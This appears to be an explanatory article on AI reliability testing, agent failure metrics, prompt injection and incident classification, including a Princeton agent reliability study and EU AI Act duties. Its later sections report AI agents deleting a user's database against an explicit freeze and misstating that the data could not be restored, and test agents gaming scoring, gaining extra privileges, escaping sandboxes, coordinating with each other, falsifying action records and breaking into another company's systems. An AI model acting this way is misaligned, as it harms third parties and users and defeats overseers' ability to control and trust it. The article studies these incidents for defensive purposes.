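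The current system cards don't provide enough evidence to choose between these views. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. But the company changed many things between the two models, and either improvement could have happened without the other.

A controlled experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would train one copy of a language model against an adaptive attacker and another copy, for the same length of time, on difficult but honest material such as garbled scans and contradictory letters. Outsiders who knew about both kinds of training would then attack both copies, and pharmacists would check both on ordinary records. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the case for treating the two problems separately would be much stronger. If each also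 improved at the other's task, and the remaining errors and successful attacks involved the same features of the letters, the experiment would provide the evidence that the shared-cause view lacks for language models.

Neither outcome would refute the single-requirement view, because that view concerns the whole system and the people who maintain it. To test it, two similar hospitals could spend the same budget in different ways. One would fund a joint team with a common set of safeguards, and the other would fund separate teams for attacks and accidents. Each hospital would then count the harmful summaries that reached a doctor from either cause.

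## What tests for internal failures can show

Ordinary letters aren't written to get around a hospital's tests, so pharmacists who check a random sample of summaries can put a margin of error on the failure rate they find. That rate applies only to the kind of records they sampled and the version of the tool they tested. Most other tests for internal failures check what happens when the records, the surroundings or the tool change.

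### Data the model has not seen

Developers usually start by testing the model on held-out data, which are examples it did not see during training. Suppose pharmacists check the model's summaries of 1,000 held-out records and find that 20 summaries are seriously wrong. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

Splitting records randomly between training and test sets can make the tool look better than it is. Letters from the same clinic, or even about the same patient, end up in both sets, so the model can do well by learning a clinic's habits. To avoid this, the developer can hold out whole clinics, or train on records up to a certain month and test on later ones. Researchers call such test sets shifted data.

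Developers can also create the shift themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this a standard test for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of disturbance, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divided the total by AlexNet's. The classifier's score was the average of the 15 ratios. Newer classifiers made fewer errors than AlexNet, but they lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet did when the pictures got worse.

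The hospital's developer could blur scans and delete characters in the same way, but these tests cover only the disturbances somebody thought of. A developer who tested five levels of blur might still never have tried a letter dated with the month first.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the pharmacists check *n* summaries and find no serious mistakes at all. If each has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of such a clean record is the reliability over *n* summaries, (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

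(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 summaries without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run like this would occur less than one time in twenty. To show that the tool fails less than once in 10,000 summaries, the pharmacists would have to check 30,000 without finding a failure, which takes 600 days at fifty a day. If they found one failure, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need to check about 47,000. Bloomfield and Rushby rule out testing alone for airliners for the same reason.

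The formula also depends on several assumptions that are easy to break. One is that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 summaries came from 20 clinics, and the tool either copes with a clinic's letters or doesn't, the pharmacists have run only 20 independent trials and can say only that the tool fails on at most about 14% of clinics. Another assumption is that the pharmacists notice every failure. If they would miss half of the serious mistakes, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Mistakes by learned models are easier to miss because, as the textbook chapter *Robust AI* points out, these models often fail silently, giving a plausible wrong answer instead of crashing.

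Tests must also match the conditions of use. *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 warning from the US aviation regulator about the four main generator control units on the Boeing 787. If all four were switched on at the same time, they would all shut down at once after 248 days of continuous power. Tests lasting 247 days would have missed the fault, however many were run. An engineer would also have been wrong to count the four units as independent backups, since the same fault could shut them all down at once.

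Finally, the tool has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that developers should retest the affected parts whenever they change a model, prompt, tool or workflow. If the summariser's developer updates the model every month, the hospital produces only about 1,500 summaries with each version. Even if pharmacists checked all of them and found nothing, the limit for that version would be 0.2%, and by then the next version would have replaced it. The earlier record is still some evidence about the new version, but nobody can say how much without knowing what the update changed.

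### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch what the system does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which concerns messages between AI agents, recommends this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live service. Netflix developed a version called chaos engineering, in which engineers cause failures in the live service itself to check that it keeps working.

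To learn how the summariser handles swapped dates, its developer could proceed like this:

1. Take 500 records for which pharmacists have agreed on a correct summary.
2. Swap the day and month on one letter in each record.
3. Run the tool and count the wrong summaries, the warnings and the summaries that came out right anyway.

If 150 summaries are seriously wrong, the fault causes a failure 30% of the time. The rate of failures from this fault in ordinary use is

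*P*(fault) · *P*(failure | fault).

If one record in 2,000 contains a swapped date, and 30% of those records produce a bad summary, about one summary in 6,700 will be bad from this fault. The experiment provides only the 30% figure. The hospital has to learn from actual use how often clinics send swapped dates, and the estimate excludes every fault that nobody thought to inject.

A hardware disturbance can flip a bit inside a chip, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and the program continues with the wrong number. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In an eight-bit number, flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4, while flipping the highest turns it into 133. *ReaLM* (2025) injects random flips into a language model's calculations, mainly in the higher bits, because timing errors often affect those. It leaves out memory faults on the grounds that error-correcting codes can deal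 with them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) varies the model, the part of the model and the stage of the calculation, because the same flip may have no effect in one place and change the answer in another.

For AI agents, many of the important faults occur in the exchange between the model and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, delays and badly structured replies at the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and other software. Such tests are still fairly new. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares six earlier agent benchmarks and lists only one as including fault injection, and only partially.

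### Running the same task again

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one run may be a poor guide to the next. Two agents that both have 90% accuracy on a set of tasks can fail in different ways. An erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
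|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average chance of eight successes in a row on a task | 43% | 90% |
| Average chance of at least one success in eight runs | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Average chance that most of three runs succeed | 97% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The 43% is 0.9⁸. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all *k* runs succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. A developer who reported only pass@8 would make the erratic agent look almost perfect.

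Outcome consistency comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs on a task, the task's score is

(2*p* − 1)².

The score is 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The erratic agent scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task, while the steady one scores 1 even on the task it always fails.

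The steady agent is easier to manage, because a hospital can find the task it fails and give that task to a person. But the erratic agent's mistakes can be easier to catch, which the consistency score doesn't show. If the hospital can run the erratic agent three times and compare the answers, most of its mistakes disappear, whereas the steady agent would just repeat its mistakes. The steady agent's weakness is also useful to an attacker, because a letter that exploits it will work every time.

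Paraphrase tests also vary the wording of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent by dividing its accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. This ratio can miss a lot of instability. If new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the agent still scores 1, even though the wording changed the outcome of twenty tasks.

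### Knowing which answers to doubt

Failures do less harm when the system can warn people about them. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A system can have either without the other.

Suppose two summarisers each get 70 of 100 summaries right. One reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist can't tell from its scores which 30 summaries are wrong. The other reports 95% for every correct summary and 85% for every wrong one. It is overconfident about its mistakes, but a pharmacist who notices the pattern can check every summary scored below 90% and find every mistake.

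The Brier score is meant to cover both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence, between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The two summarisers then score 0.79 and 0.78. A buyer who saw only these scores would think the summarisers interchangeable, which is a good reason to report calibration and discrimination separately as well.

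### Watching the system in use

Tests before release can't cover later changes, so the hospital has to keep checking. Suppose a pharmacist checks ten of the fifty summaries produced each day, and an update introduces a mistake into 1% of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the pharmacist would need about 300 checks, or thirty days, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. By then, doctors would have received about fifteen wrong summaries.

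Signals that are easier to collect can shorten the delay. Pan and colleagues suggest watching the inputs for unusual changes and counting how often the system declines to answer or a person overrules it. In the hospital, a sudden rise in mismatches between the summaries and the pharmacy's list would probably reveal the date fault within days.

Counts from real use must be analysed carefully, as Pan and colleagues show with records from self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars in California report how far the cars drive and each time one leaves autonomous mode, which usually doesn't involve a crash. Four companies reported 479 of these events between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after a correction for this, the data were consistent with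 anything from a monthly fall of about 5% to a rise of 1%. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same correction. Ignoring mileage would also have changed the companies' ranking.

### Twelve measures of fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton combined most of these methods in one test of AI agents, in a study that appeared at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They drew four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean only how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm this could do.

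The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code, and they used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

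Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of data and tools, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to identify rule violations and rate their severity.

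The table lists the twelve measures, with the lowest and highest scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
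| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Paraphrases | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
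| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success, in groups of similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | 0.39–0.88 |

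The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

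A single model's results differed greatly between benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that injected faults and paraphrases caused no measurable loss on the airline tasks, while changed formats reduced the ratio to 0.92.

Paraphrases revealed clearer differences between the models than faults did, especially on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do no harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

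Calibration improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, although overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench in newer models but stagnated or declined on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers would have helped very little with most models.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the tracker, ten of the fifteen agents had an average severity of at least 0.5, the weight of a medium violation, when they broke a rule.

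### How far to trust the scores

The test's design partly explains the high scores for faults. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent receives a lasting fault on about 2% of calls instead of 20%. Nine in ten injected faults are also obvious, such as a timeout or an error message. None resembles the swapped date, where a tool returns a plausible but wrong result.

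The first version of the consistency measure scored every task with mixed results as zero because it used a statistical correction meant for estimating from small samples. Four outside readers noticed the problem, and the formula has since been replaced. Under the new formula, an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. With only five runs, the measure still slightly overstates consistency. The erratic agent, whose true score is 0.64, would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

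Some GAIA answers had also leaked. Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases went straight to a website that hosted the solutions. The researchers closed these routes for the final version. Paraphrasing a question can also make it easier. One published example replaces a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower with a question about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

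Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. They used two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The 26 airline tasks are too few to assess the risk of rare disasters. If an agent had no serious violations in its 130 ordinary runs, the upper limit on its rate of serious violations would be 2.3%, assuming the runs were independent. But repeated runs of the same task are not independent, and 26 independent trials would give a limit of about 11%.

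An overall score of 0.85 is not an 85% probability, so a hospital can't use it to predict failures per month. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't estimate reliability in the classical sense, which would require an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of tasks. An agent on the open web may encounter pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This also undermines the 3/*n* rule for such agents, because there is no settled population from which to draw the *n* trials.

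### Whether better models will make the measures unnecessary

Separate reliability measures might become redundant as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as the erratic and steady agents do.

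The formula for outcome consistency determines how large such differences can be. The average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with accuracy *a* of at least 50% must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)².

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The measure adds a great deal of information when accuracy is 70% but almost none when it is 99%. The objection is right about this measure for easy tasks, and it will become right for harder ones if accuracy keeps rising. Even at 99% accuracy, though, doctors on a ward with fifty summaries a day would still want to know which ones were wrong, because they would get a wrong one every other day on average.

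The tracker's scores give the objection some support. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. Part of this comes from how the researchers built the score. An agent that always states its true success rate gets a Brier measure of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even if it is no more honest or better at spotting its mistakes. Accuracy correlates much less with outcome consistency (about 0.43) and robustness to paraphrasing (about 0.1). Fifteen related models are a small sample, but these figures suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent will behave on a second attempt or with different wording.

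Later results support this. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* is subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". Stronger models released after the newest one in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

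Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and accidental faults, so higher scores on all twelve measures would not show whether an agent can withstand attacks. The software that replaces a tool's reply with a truncated one could also insert a planted instruction to test this. But it injects faults into tool calls at random, and most of an airline agent's calls only look something up, whereas an attacker would wait for the call that decides the refund.

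## Whether the distinction holds for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The hospital's summariser would be an agent if it could book blood tests, write to other clinics and update the medicine list. A doctor can catch a false line in a summary before anyone acts on it, but an agent that made the same error might already have cancelled a prescription by the time the doctor noticed.

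Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to sort by where the cause lies and whether anyone intended harm. A planted instruction, a deleted database and a break-in by a company's own test agents are each hard to sort for a different reason.

### Instructions hidden in a letter

Prompt injection resembles an ordinary attack in that an outsider writes the text and means harm, but it works because developers trained the model to follow instructions. They can't remove that behaviour without making the model useless.

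Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so the visitor can enter text that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's text apart. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains why language models have no equivalent. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training can make it less likely to follow an instruction in a letter, but nothing inside the model marks the letter as data. The agency therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

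According to The Record, the post's author prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. The forger can't change the medicine list himself, so he tricks the agent into doing it. The known fixes for older confused deputies don't work for language models either. The resulting advice, reported in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), is to limit the damage a successful injection can do. The hospital might require a pharmacist's approval whenever an agent that has read outside letters wants to change a prescription. Such limits make agents less useful, and the person who proposed one defence admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

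Some developers have similar doubts about filters. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small screening model can miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle or role-play that the larger main model can decode. A screening model as powerful as the main one would slow down every request and cost more to run. Red Hat's engineers therefore regard filters as a safety net at best. The newest models resist injection much better than older ones, so the doubt is about whether injection can be eliminated completely.

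The same behaviour can do harm without an attacker, as with the consultant's innocent note to a colleague, and an agent can act on its mistake. If a surgeon advises a dentist to stop a patient's blood thinner before an extraction, an agent that reads a copy of the advice might stop the medicine at once, although nobody has booked the extraction. The pharmacist's approval would catch both this mistake and the forger's instruction. Intent still matters afterwards because a forger who fails may write again, which the surgeon has no reason to do.

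### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from development databases, and would offer a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code.

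Nobody attacked the agent, so this was an internal failure. Yet separating the databases is ordinary security practice, and it would also have stopped an agent following a planted instruction to delete everything.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day and breaks a standing instruction once in 10,000 actions will break it about once every five days. If the agent has no access to the live database, those lapses can't delete the data, whatever causes them.

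### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from other systems.

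According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents began to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords, similar credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

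OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

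### What drove the agents

An agent proves that it has solved a task by handing in a secret string of characters. The agents soon worked out how to calculate these strings without solving anything. But they assumed in their written reasoning that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about this scorer. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the strings they already had.

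The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. These counts are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

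OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but it also names three conditions that made the attack possible: impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that the behaviour had grown during training, where some tasks were accidentally impossible to do in the intended way and agents that got around the obstacle received a reward. One agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gained extra privileges on its computer, changed the time and got the reward.

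A later analysis concerns the scoring. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises American press reports from October 2026, describes work by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent caught cheating received the same failing mark as one that admitted it couldn't do the task. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and cheating goes unnoticed with probability *q*. On an impossible task, an honest agent gets 0 and a cheating agent expects *q*. If the scorer subtracts a penalty *c* for getting caught, the cheating agent expects

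*q* − (1 − *q*) · *c*,

which is negative only when *c* is larger than *q*/(1 − *q*). A penalty of 0.25 is enough to cancel the gain if one cheat in five goes unnoticed, but it has to reach 4 if four in five do. A penalty also gives agents more to gain from hiding what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had already falsified part of the record of their actions, though only in small tests.

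These results don't measure how often agents in OpenAI's products would break into infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to do so during this test.

### An internal failure that attacked somebody else

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true of its goal, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the activity as outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human,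 and none that alerted one.

Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials whether or not a program can have intentions. If deliberate attempts by programs count as attacks, Hugging Face was attacked. OpenAI had an internal failure, because its own model, training and test caused the incident. In dependable computing terms, a failure of OpenAI's system became an external fault for Hugging Face's system.

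The incident also resembles prompt injection, because the agents acted on messages from unapproved sources. Wijk and colleagues think some agents may have treated other agents' requests as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings.

The strongest reason to separate attacks from failures was that an attacker searches for the worst input, while accidents happen by chance. OpenAI's agents didn't fit this distinction, because they searched for a way out even though nobody was attacking OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular way out, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would find it. That agent could then tell the others. A developer who tests such agents has to plan for the worst route they could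 find, as if facing an attacker, and can't rely on the average rate of accidents.

OpenAI's early response shows the risk of a narrow label. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages, and allowed the test to continue. After an outage on 4 July, they found that agents had taken control of the service, so they closed the weaknesses they knew about and removed the agents' access. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again and had reached the internet. The staff had repaired the software, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the habits learned in training. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the messages.

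The public labels changed too. OpenAI (2026) first announced a "security incident". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later explained that the company had come to see the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. The security research firm IANS gave a third description in its headline, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). All three descriptions can be true, and each leads to a different fix.

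### Where Microsoft's categories put the three cases

Microsoft published its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, before the Replit and Hugging Face incidents. Its red team collected failures from its own tests of agents, revised the list with colleagues across the company, and interviewed outside practitioners.

The taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. A security failure harms the agent system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes what the system is trying to do. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example when a system serves some users worse than others without instructions to do so. Novel failures, such as problems in communication between agents, have been seen only in agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems. Bias and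 invented facts are existing failures that become more likely or more harmful in agents.

Unlike Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, these definitions sort failures mainly by their effects, regardless of whether anyone intended harm. They would classify the three cases roughly as follows.

| Case | Security or safety | Novel or existing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Security, because an outsider changes what the system does | Existing, because it also works on a summariser without tools |
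| Replit | Security if the database counts as part of the system, otherwise safety because a user lost data | Existing, because chatbots also disregard instructions, though with smaller effects |
| Hugging Face | Security for OpenAI's compromised systems, and safety for the harm to another company | Novel for the coordination between agents, existing for the cheating |

Only prompt injection has a single clear place in the taxonomy. The unclear placement of other failures is less of a problem for engineers who use the taxonomy as a design checklist, as Microsoft recommends, than for incident responders who need one team to take charge. For memory poisoning, its worked example, Microsoft suggests checking every change to an agent's memory and limiting which parts of the system can read or write it.

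### Three answers

People who treat attacks and failures separately can keep the distinction and add a category for agents that exceed their authority without an attacker. OpenAI is doing something like this by adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for safety incidents. A separate category makes sense because the repairs differ. Blocking a sender helps against a forger, but changing the training rewards would have done more to correct OpenAI's agents. But responders have to know why an agent acted, and finding out took three experts six days with the help of many AI agents, so a hospital would have to guess on the first night.

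On the single-requirement view, responders can set motive aside and ask how much harm an action could do and whether anyone authorised it. OpenAI's planned procedure also uses severity levels, with triggers such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Pan and colleagues find that such incidents involve all four of their diagnostic levels. They suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's but trusting the agent no more than an unknown piece of software. Separate controls, which the agent can't waive, then check its actions.

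However, "authorised" needs a careful definition. Lemkin's agent had the technical permission to delete the database but not its user's consent. An agent that sends a patient's record to a forger may have both permission and general consent to send letters, but it has no legitimate request for this one. A useful rule therefore has to cover what the agent can do, what its user has asked for, and where each instruction came from.

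The shared-cause view attributes all three cases to one weakness, that the model doesn't reliably keep to the limits set by the people it works for. A line in a letter, an unfinished task or a message from another agent can outweigh those limits. This fits the Hugging Face incident well, since unsolved tasks and messages from other agents both contributed. But obeying a forger means following an instruction the model should have rejected, which is the opposite of ignoring a freeze. Training a model to distrust letters might not reduce its persistence with impossible tasks. The three cases have similar results, which is weaker evidence for a shared cause than a common mechanism would be.

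The second answer is at present the most useful in the first hours, because responders can see what an agent did long before they know why. They still need to investigate the cause before they restart the agent, as OpenAI's experience in early July shows.

### Incident data that could decide between them

Three well-known incidents can't settle the question, and a longer list might not either. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If both numbers are right, two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record, and the published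 ones may have been unusually serious.

Even a complete count of incidents doesn't give a rate unless the number of runs is also known. Eighty incidents would be one in 12,500 over a million runs, but one in 125 over 10,000. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They propose registries that record how many systems are in use and how many hours they work or how often they call tools. Developers would also need to report the attempts that their controls blocked, because otherwise better controls would make the agents themselves look better behaved.

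With such records, each view makes a prediction that researchers could check:

- If origin and intent matter most, they should predict which repairs work and how soon a similar incident returns. Attacks should come back in new forms more often than internal failures do. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this, since the behaviour returned within days without an attacker.
- If severity and authorisation are enough, responders who see only an agent's actions, permissions and effects should contain incidents as well as responders who also know the suspected motive. Researchers could give both groups the same 100 past cases and compare their decisions with what later investigations found.
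- If there is one weakness, models that obey planted instructions more often should also exceed their authority more often when nobody attacks them, after allowing for differences in ability. Training against either problem should reduce both.

Checking the last prediction requires the most detailed records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI has published its own findings about training in the Hugging Face case, but the terms of the outside investigation excluded that subject and the question of whether the incident was part of a wider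 pattern.

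## What European law requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires robustness only of "high-risk" systems, and not before December 2027. These include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, and systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets credit or a university place. The hospital's summariser would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

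### Two paragraphs of one article

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle. It then covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs.

Article 15(4), on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. The invented diagnosis and the clinic's new date format would both fall under this requirement. Providers must take technical and organisational measures against such problems, which may include redundancy, with backup or fail-safe plans such as printing the pharmacy's medicine list when a summary fails a check.

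The same paragraph requires providers to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that feedback can also harm a system that has stopped learning. For example, if a doctor copies a wrong line from an AI tool's summary into a patient's notes, the tool may later read that line and repeat it. They think the general duty of accuracy may still require providers to address such cases.

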